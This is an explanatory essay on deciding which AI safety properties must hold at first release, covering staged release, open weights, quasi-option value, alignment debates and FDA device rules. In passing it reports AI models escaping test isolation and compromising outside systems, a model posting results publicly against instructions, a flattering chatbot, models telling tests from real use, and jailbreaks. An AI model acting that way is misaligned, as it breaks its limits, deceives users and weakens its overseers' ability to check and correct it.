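# Deciding which AI safety properties must hold at first release

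## What a first release is and what can still be changed after it

Releasing an AI system means making it available to people outside the team that built it, whether a few or everyone. Developers always release with some faults they know about and others they discover when users do. A safety property is something that must be true of a system for it to be acceptably safe, such as refusing to help build a weapon. If a developer will not launch without a particular property, it is a release requirement, and developers call its absence "launch-blocking". Developers leave other faults to be repaired after launch by a change called a patch.

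Whether a safety property must hold at an AI system's first release or can be left for later repair depends on two things. One is how fast the developer can notice and repair a fault. The other is how much of the harm done in the meantime is irreversible, meaning that it remains after the fault is repaired.

### From training to a running service

Most of the cost of a large model goes into pre-training. The developer feeds a network of simple computing units billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network gets something wrong. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, and together they make up the trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of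 specialised chips. The next phase, post-training, is shorter and takes less computing but much more human labour. People rate the model's answers, the algorithm reinforces the answers they prefer, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. In this phase, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

An AI product includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers usually add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first word. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous, and set rules about who may use the service and for what. System prompts, classifiers and usage rules are all safeguards, meaning measures inside the model or around it that lower the chance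 or size of harm.

Developers stack safeguards because each one fails against some attacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues cite a single crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train a model to resist such attacks, but only after someone has found specific examples of each weakness to train against.

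How much a developer can do about a weakness after release depends on where the model's weights are. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers the developer controls, and users send in requests over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's current safeguards, and a fix reaches all users at once. With an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. The developer's filters and logs don't cover these private copies, and further training can remove the refusals that post-training added. Websites that host the weights can delete them, which stops many casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

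A developer does not always get to choose between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

### What a developer can change, and how fast

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that AI companies prepare for dangerous behaviour after launch much as security teams prepare for break-ins, with a cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists their corrections, which are mostly changes to access: restrictions on particular users, caps on how often people can call the model, limits on features or permitted uses, and, in the extreme case, a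 complete shutdown. All of these can be made quickly because they don't change the model's weights.

Changes to the model's behaviour vary more in how long they take. For example, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and found that it flattered users. On 29 April the software developer Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said that a first fix, a change to the system prompt, had gone out the night before. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollback to an earlier version began on 28 April. Users had that version by 2 May. OpenAI probably spent most of the time between launch and first fix noticing the fault and settling on a remedy, since rewriting a paragraph of instructions takes very little time.

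The table gives rough times, counted from when a developer decides to act. Figures marked "estimate" are judgements based on the kind of work involved, with no documented case cited here.

| What changes | What the change involves | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Rewriting the text that precedes every conversation | Hours to a day |
| Access rules | Blocking accounts, capping use, switching off a feature or the whole service | Minutes to hours (estimate) |
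| Classifiers | Adjusting or retraining the filter, then checking that it does not block harmless requests | Days to weeks (estimate) |
| The trained model, by rollback | Returning users to an earlier version | Days |
| The trained model, by more training | New post-training and fresh tests | Weeks (estimate); pre-training from scratch takes weeks or months |
| Copies of the weights in other hands | Publishing a better version, which holders of the old one may ignore | Never, for the existing copies |

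The faster changes in the table have two limits. A rollback needs an earlier version to return to, and a product on its first release may have none, in which case the developer can only restrict it or take it down. A new line in the system prompt or a tighter filter may hide a tendency that remains in the weights, and a later jailbreak can expose it.

### Kinds of safety property

People outside the field tend to think of resistance to misuse first. A model with this property will not give a user the steps for making a nerve agent, even when the user disguises the request as fiction or splits it into innocent-looking parts.

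The model's own conduct is a separate matter, because it can cause harm even when the user wants none. It matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. An agent asked to fix a bug in one program should leave other programs alone and should not work around a restriction that gets in its way. Conduct is hard to test before launch. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

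A reliable model gets things right, but errors that are hard to recognize can go unreported for a long time. For example, a doctor might ask a model whether an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take a blood thinner. The patient risks a stroke without the drug and internal bleeding with it, and even an experienced doctor needs time to judge whether the model's answer is sound.

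Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though the developer may have judged the stolen model too dangerous to release that way. Eleven of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include measures to secure the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

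The remaining kind is the means of noticing and repairing faults. For example, OpenAI built a monitor for a model that works on long tasks. The monitor follows the whole sequence of the model's actions, looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit the user set, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

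Some of these kinds of safety property can be left until after release more safely than others. A developer that plans to find faults after launch needs a way to detect them from the first day. Weight security also needs to be in place at release, because securing the weights after they have been stolen protects only later models. The case is more debatable for misuse, conduct and reliability, and depends on what a given failure would do before the developer could patch it.

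### Several moments of release

One model can have several first releases, and the earliest comes when employees outside the team that built it start using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, deployment inside the company and deployment outside it. It assigns isolated test environments to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale to external deployment. A model can harm outsiders before any of them has access to it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

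Selected partners often get access next. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give it only a limited release. Widening access in steps like this is called staged release, and it is meant to reveal faults while few people are exposed to them.

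General release to the public is the moment that draws the most attention. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it if progress by January does not satisfy him (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A promise to hold a model back can cover only one of these moments, so it matters which one the developer means.

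A company can build a new product on a model that has been on sale for a year, with new tools and new users. The weights are the same, but the earlier tests may no longer apply. When a chatbot misreads a request, it writes a bad paragraph that the user can ignore, but the same model with access to an email account can send a message to a client by mistake. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* lists new integrations and uses among the reasons an assessment before launch cannot find every risk.

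### GPT-2: a staged release in 2019

OpenAI tried staging early with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it and could do little by today's standards. It had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and had trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. When OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and automated phishing. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so first and to gain time for discussion, but said it was not sure the decision was right.

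OpenAI's February announcement promised only a further public discussion in six months. MIT Technology Review described the turn to "staged release" in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected research partners studied the larger versions before the public could. OpenAI said the intervals would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage. It was waiting for research on bias, detection and misuse to give it the confidence to publish the larger versions, and watching how soon others would build their own.

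The evidence gathered during GPT-2's staged release was mixed. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, and in August OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Others had meanwhile trained larger models. OpenAI still released the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so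 the last step seemed to add little.

So OpenAI went ahead even though one of its three questions, detection, was plainly unsolved. The absence of known misuse was weak support for that decision, because nobody could monitor what people did with downloaded copies, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The intervals between stages were also short. OpenAI allowed about three months per stage, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

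Each stage also released weights. In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan for the full model. Such a change could have stopped the next release, but every copy of that version would have stayed in circulation. The developer of a hosted model can instead give more users access to the same model in stages, and can restrict access again if something goes wrong.

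## The argument for learning from release and the argument from irreversible harm

In *Our principles* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's fear of releasing GPT-2's weights misplaced. He also credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its name for staged release in which the lessons from each system shape the next one. The main argument against relying on this method is that a developer cannot repair some harms after seeing them. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to weigh the value of learning against the risk of irreversible harm.

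### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in June 2020. It expected people to misuse the model for political disinformation. Because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand, OpenAI capped the length of the model's output. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of users who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. A trial with longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were a greater danger than long articles.

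This is decent evidence that laboratory forecasts of misuse can go wrong, since OpenAI had studied disinformation for years and still built a safeguard against the wrong form of it. The standard tests didn't help much either. Some used multiple-choice questions, for instance, while real users asked the model to write freely. But the record covers only misuse that OpenAI detected, and none of the examples was nearly as harmful as a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the post that the approach may not suit every AI system and that some models will benefit more than others from study before release.

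OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave two reasons for releasing gradually. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, but thought there was a limit to what it could learn in a lab, because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse the model. It also thought society needed time to adjust to more capable AI. This second reason would apply even to a model without faults, since a school, for example, may need a year to change how it sets essays. The two reasons can call for releases of different sizes. A few hundred testers may be enough to find a fault, but releasing a model only to them would do very little to help society adjust.

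By early 2025, OpenAI had added an assumption about how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can, might arrive. In the first, AI jumps suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI once held this view. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. If a model's risks became unacceptable, however, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself.

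Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-2's release, objected to this account. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had shared lessons at each stage. He also thought the statement put the burden of proof on whoever sees a danger, so that a developer would keep releasing until someone proved the danger. OpenAI seems to have edited the statement since. The version that Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls the caution of the GPT-2 period "disproportionate", while OpenAI's page now has "outsized". Altman's principles of April 2026, which promise caution under uncertainty and looser constraints as evidence accumulates, are closer to Brundage's position.

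OpenAI's best example of an early failure with limited consequences comes from inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why it built the monitor for long tasks described in the previous section. A long-running model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed while a limited group was using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added the monitor and then restored limited access. Models that did better on the new tests also behaved better in real use.

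One of the incidents was harder to undo. The model had instructions to post a result only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it also published the result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method and used it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. Little harm came of this because the result was only a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous result either.

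Altman defended the method again in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems. He called the intrusions lessons and said that contact with reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But he thinks the world should accept only bounded risks that people understand, in exchange for the benefits, and not catastrophic ones, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities also gives weight to whether a harm can be remedied.

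### Quasi-option value

The economic argument for waiting was first made about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when to develop a natural area if its value when preserved is still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might estimate the average benefits of the road and the forest, and build if the road's were higher. Henry showed that this planner will make irreversible choices too often, because the comparison ignores that a planner who waits can still build the road later, but one who builds cannot bring back the forest.

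Quasi-option value measures what the averages leave out. It is the expected value of deciding after the facts are known, minus the value of deciding without them, for someone who has held back so far. In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified:

quasi-option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ is the later benefit without the project, B₁ is the later benefit with it, and E is the average over all the ways the facts could turn out. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the better option in each case, while in the second they must pick one option for all cases. Someone who knows the facts could always make that same single choice, so the difference is never negative. The result doesn't assume risk aversion.

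Guidance from the OECD notes that quasi-option value applies only where there is an opportunity to learn more. Without one, the decision-maker gains nothing by waiting. Even a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean that waiting is right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. That net benefit can be negative, because waiting also forgoes a period of benefits. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

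The mathematics is clearest when the choice is all-or-nothing. When people can choose how much to build, and the benefits are not proportional to the amount built, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour building less now.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would be worth 10 to society in each of two periods, but has a 0.1 chance of a serious fault. If the developer learns of the fault, it withdraws the model or doesn't release it. Releasing the model in the first period would reveal any fault by the end of that period, and so would studying it for that period without users. Either way, the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because there is a 0.9 chance that the developer has a sound model to offer.

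In one version, the fault causes harm of 50, which stops on withdrawal, and in the other it causes irreversible harm of 200. The 200 could be the same 50 per period, continuing for three more periods after withdrawal. Each sum below is the first-period benefit, minus the expected harm, plus the value of the second period.

| Choice in the first period | Fault costs 50, harm stops on withdrawal | Fault costs 200, harm cannot be undone |
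|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 − (0.1 × 50) + 9 = 14 | 10 − (0.1 × 200) + 9 = −1 |
| Study that reveals the fault | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Release to 2% of users, harm grows with exposure | 0.2 − 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 | 0.2 − 0.4 + 9 = 8.8 |
| Release to 2% of users, one exposure does all the harm | 0.2 − 5 + 9 = 4.2 | 0.2 − 20 + 9 = −10.8 |

If the harm would be 50, the developer should release now, because delaying release for study would lose 10 in benefits to avoid an expected harm of 5. If the harm would be 200, study is better, because the same loss of 10 would avoid an expected harm of 20. The two options break even at a harm of 100.

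The quasi-option value is the value of studying the model in the first period minus the value of holding it back and learning nothing. If the fault costs 50, a developer that has learned nothing would release in the second period and expect 10 − 5 = 5. If the fault costs 200, it would expect 10 − 20 = −10 from release, so it would withhold the model and get 0. Study is worth 9 in both cases, so the quasi-option value is 4 with the smaller cost and 9 with the larger. When the fault costs 50, releasing now is still the better choice, even though the quasi-option value is positive.

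Staging a release limits harm that grows with the number of users. If a model gives some users bad medical advice, a release to 2% of them does about 2% of the harm. But a model that can walk someone through making a pathogen may do all its harm through one user. If that user is in the first 2%, the developer takes on the whole risk for a fiftieth of the benefit. The figure of −10.8 assumes this worst case. If the dangerous user were equally likely to be any of the users, a 2% release would usually exclude that person, but it would then usually fail to reveal the fault as well.

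### If only release can reveal the fault

The table assumes that study finds the fault as well as use does. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning", and they use "dependent learning" for cases where only going ahead reveals the facts. Under dependent learning, the study in the table delays the decision without revealing anything about the fault. Its value drops from 9 to 5 when the harm from the fault is 50, and to 0 when the harm is 200.

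With the harm set at 200, releasing to everyone is still a mistake, because its value of −1 is worse than never releasing. The 2% release, with a value of 8.8, is now clearly the best choice if harm grows with exposure, but if a single exposure does all the harm, the developer should never release the model.

For intermediate costs, the choice between a full release and none depends entirely on whether study can find the fault. At a cost of 150, a full release is worth 10 − 15 + 9 = 4, which is worse than a study that works (9) but better than never releasing (0). This ranking holds for any cost between 100 and 190. Two developers could therefore agree on the danger and the benefits but disagree about launching because one trusts laboratory tests more.

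Fisher and Hanemann treated it as a question of fact whether people have to act in order to learn. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds oil in commercial quantities. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental damage was usually more like the forest case. AI has examples of both. Experts can test before launch whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but the effect of a flattering chatbot on millions of people over several months is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

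They also asked how much development it takes to get the information, which matters for staged release. Suppose the 2% release reveals a fault only half the time, a fault does 200 in harm, and harm grows with exposure. If the developer always released in full after a trial that found no fault, a sound model would contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the expected value, and an undetected faulty model would contribute 0.05 × (10 − 200) = −9.5. The total is −0.5, so the developer should withhold the model even if the trial finds no fault. The trial then lowers expected value by 0.2 without changing the decision. OpenAI's early stages of releasing GPT-2 were a trial of this kind, since they produced no strong evidence of misuse, although the harm at stake was smaller.

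### What economists' models of AI add

Several economists have applied this reasoning to AI with more realistic models, but they give opposite advice because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that depend on it may then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, and it does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as its confidence grows.

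Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly because it is improving faster. This follows if the damage grows with the technology's productivity, as it might if more capable AI is also more dangerous when misused. The abstract of the published *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is more guarded than the working paper. In it, the damage must also be large, and adoption only "typically" speeds up over time. Unregulated companies adopt the technology inefficiently because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. According to Quartz, they tentatively recommended taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors.

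Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumed instead that regulators find out about harms only when people use AI in the real world. Under that assumption, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists the harms he has in mind: misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. His argument is stronger when adoption can be reversed, so it is weakest for the harms that worry his opponents most. He doesn't recommend releasing everything at once. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposed small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause, to find harms while there is still time to limit the damage.

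So both models can be right about different harms. A developer deciding on one release may face both kinds of learning, and would have to sort its safety properties by which kind applies. A RAND model of releasing automated vehicles early also depends on how much is learned through use.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines which rules would lead developers to choose well when nobody knows in advance how much an AI system will harm outsiders. In its model, an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risk well, and requiring approval or testing before full release is not enough by itself. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome, because liability gives developers a reason to act on what the tests show. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, since a bankrupt company pays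 only part of the damage.

Liability can also discourage useful products. A draft of Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a company's decisions before and after launch. Before launch, the company pays for experiments and eventually either launches or gives up. After launch it keeps learning, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. The paper compares approval before launch, forced withdrawal and liability, and concludes that regulators who use approval should set a lenient standard. It also finds that regulators should shield companies from liability when a product brings large benefits to others, because liability would discourage the launch. This argument depends largely on the option to withdraw, since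 approving a doubtful product is reasonable only if taking it off the market ends the losses.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that nobody would survive the most important AI failure to learn from it. He wrote that people must get alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend) right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system could kill everyone. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they could fail repeatedly and start again, as they do in most sciences.

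Yudkowsky argued that practice on weaker systems won't carry over well to stronger ones, because some of the worst problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. A weak model has no real opportunity to overpower its developers, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the chance. In terms of the worked example, one exposure does all the harm, the cost is vastly greater than 200, and the small early release may not reveal the fault.

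John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, Wentworth reasoned, people will probably survive anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. It might fail because capabilities jump suddenly, or because an AI behaves well in order to deceive the people checking it. It might also fail for the more ordinary reason that people cannot fix a problem they don't notice. Wentworth imagined someone asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator, building it, finding that it works and sharing the plans online, without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. The generator passes every test its owner thought of, and if someone later discovers the danger, nobody can take back the plans.

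Wentworth's advice on where to do research is sound if he is right about which cases are dangerous, but it does not establish how likely those cases are. The fusion example is the most relevant to release decisions because it could happen without a sudden jump or a deceptive AI. A harmless version of the same problem occurred when OpenAI's model published its training method on GitHub, although in that case OpenAI noticed at once.

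Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he denied that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and thought Yudkowsky repeatedly conflated the two claims. For example, researchers can build small models that show alignment failures and test remedies on them. Christiano thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces developers to solve the problem before going ahead, and the evidence from small failures will be open to dispute.

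Christiano's distinction seems right, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly supports it, since a failure under limited use led to tests that improved later behaviour. But that model could not have done anything close to the harm Yudkowsky fears, so the episode doesn't show whether such lessons carry over to systems that could. OpenAI said in 2025 that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

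Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compared the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can rarely repair once it is out of reach. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the idea of a single attempt depends on a sudden leap in capability, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people will see many intermediate systems fail and can learn from each. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, answered that even gradual progress eventually passes a point after which people cannot recover from a failure, and that they may not know when they are passing it.

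Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the critical point, but it does improve the odds that developers reach it prepared, because the last safe system would more closely resemble the first dangerous one. How much this helps depends on whether developers stop to study each system, and they have little time for that if they take many small steps quickly.

Some dangers also arise before any release. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, David Janků accepts that tests before launch miss problems. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. But a developer could also create a dangerous model, decide not to release it, and then have it stolen. Janků concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build. Withholding the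 model doesn't protect anyone from a stolen copy, so the critical moment for this danger is the end of training or earlier.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in capability. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A developer therefore could not count on gathering its safety evidence after passing a threshold.

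Altman and Brockman also acknowledged the institutional difficulty that Christiano had described. They wrote that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. Their proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to developers that did not.

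## Medical devices: what US rules require before approval and what they allow later

Since 1976, US medical device law has had answers to the questions of checking and enforcement that Altman and Brockman left open. The maker of a risky device must show its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the device, and the agency can refuse permission or withdraw it later. The FDA has also published its reasoning about which evidence can wait until after approval.

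### Three routes to market

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by the risk to patients if a device fails. Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, without FDA review. Class II devices pose moderate risks. Class III is mainly for devices that support or sustain life, and for others whose risks the FDA cannot yet control with general rules. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) describes the resulting routes to market.

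| Route | Which devices take it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with trials in patients |
| De Novo | New kinds of device that would otherwise need premarket approval, but whose risks the FDA can control with less | The same reasonable assurance, with rules for that kind of device taken into account |
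| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II devices that resemble one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device, often without testing on patients |

There is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. To count as effective, the device must also give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The maker states the device's intended use in advance and has to show safety and effectiveness only for that use.

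The test for 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, is narrower. The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and that any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the predicate never had a rigorous clinical test, the new device can be cleared without one and then serve as the predicate for another. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* raises this concern about AI devices, nearly all of which have come to market through 510(k). Of these AI devices, 78 percent are for radiology.

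### What can wait until after approval

The FDA's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) explains when a company seeking premarket approval can collect some evidence after approval instead. The law requires the agency to consider whether evidence of effectiveness can wait in this way. No affordable trial can answer every question, because a trial of a few hundred patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in ten thousand, and a one-year trial will miss a part that breaks in its fifth year. Relying more on later data gets devices to patients sooner, but the FDA warns that it could undermine their safety if the data do not arrive.

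The guidance lists eleven situations in which later data may be acceptable. Most involve a harm that is rare or slow to appear, or a technology that doctors already know well. For example, the FDA approved some contact lenses for 30 days of continuous wear in the 1980s, and a later study linked longer wear to a rare but severe infection of the cornea. Manufacturers cut the limit to seven days. In the late 1990s they developed a material that let more oxygen reach the eye, and asked for 30 days again. The infection was too rare for a normal trial to measure, so the FDA proposed a large trial of related but milder eye problems before approval. After approval, a study covering about 5,000 patient-years of wear measured how often the infection occurred.

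A device can also be released in stages by feature instead of by group of users. For example, a laboratory test may detect both common and rare mutations, but its maker may have good evidence only for the common ones. The FDA can approve the test if its software hides the results for the rare mutations. The maker keeps collecting data and unlocks those results when the evidence supports them.

Before the FDA approves a device, the data must show that its benefits probably outweigh its risks, even if the maker promises further studies. If that judgement depends on a safeguard, the maker must show before approval that the safeguard works. The FDA allows later confirmation only if the safeguard is not fundamental to the decision. It also wants more data before approval when a company changes a design substantially, for instance by using new materials, because experience with the old design is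 then a poorer guide.

The FDA's rule about safeguards would be useful for AI. Suppose a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release without a classifier that blocks requests about weapons. Under the rule, the developer would need evidence that the classifier works before releasing the model, but could wait until after launch to measure how often it blocks harmless questions.

### How much uncertainty the FDA accepts

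The 2019 guidance gives a numerical example of the trade-off, using a hypothetical device for a condition that resists existing treatments. The FDA will approve the device if the trial shows, with enough confidence, that it works in more than 70 percent of patients. In the trial, it works in 74 percent. The number of patients the trial needs depends on how large a risk of error the FDA will accept.

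| Uncertainty accepted | Chance that a device with a true success rate of only 70% passes by luck | Patients needed before approval | Study required afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Up to 2.5% | 535 | None |
| Modest | Up to 5% | 385 | Modest |
| High | Up to 20% | 125 | Substantial, using a patient registry or something similar |

So the company could start selling the device after testing it on less than a quarter of the usual number of patients, if it ran a larger study later. The FDA stresses that the figures are only illustrations, and that the highest level of uncertainty would be appropriate only in rare circumstances. It is more willing to accept uncertainty when the illness is serious, the alternatives are poor and patients would take the risk. Under a separate exemption for conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year, a company does not have to demonstrate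 effectiveness.

The FDA also considers how likely the later study is to happen. A promised study has no quasi-option value if it never produces data. Patients have little reason to join a study when they can get the device without it, and the FDA admits that this has caused problems. It is more confident when a registry already collects the data.

If a company does not deliver a promised study, the FDA can treat the device as illegally marketed and seek its seizure, a court order or fines. It can also withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing. For devices approved early because they meet an urgent need, the 2019 guidance adds a deadline for the data. The FDA generally intends to schedule a public meeting of outside advisers soon after that deadline, and to cancel it if the data raise no questions. This is a good arrangement because the review happens by default. But the FDA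 also promises to be reasonably flexible when a study runs late for reasons outside the company's control, and withdrawing approval does not remove devices already implanted in patients.

### A heart lead and a pacemaker update

The 2015 guidance uses leads, the wires that connect a pacemaker or defibrillator to the heart, as an example of a device for which some evidence can be collected after approval. Short studies predict a lead's electrical performance well, but many mechanical failures appear only years after surgery, and a lead should last about ten years. The FDA therefore accepts one or two years of data before approval and typically has the maker follow 1,000 patients for five years afterwards. Requiring ten years of data before approval would keep every improved lead from patients for a decade.

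In 2004, Medtronic began selling the Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator lead that the FDA had approved as a modification of earlier leads, without a trial in patients. Over time, some of the wires fractured. A fractured lead can give a conscious patient repeated, painful shocks or fail to deliver a lifesaving one. Medtronic stopped sales in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads worldwide. It estimated that about 2.3 percent would fracture within 30 months of surgery.

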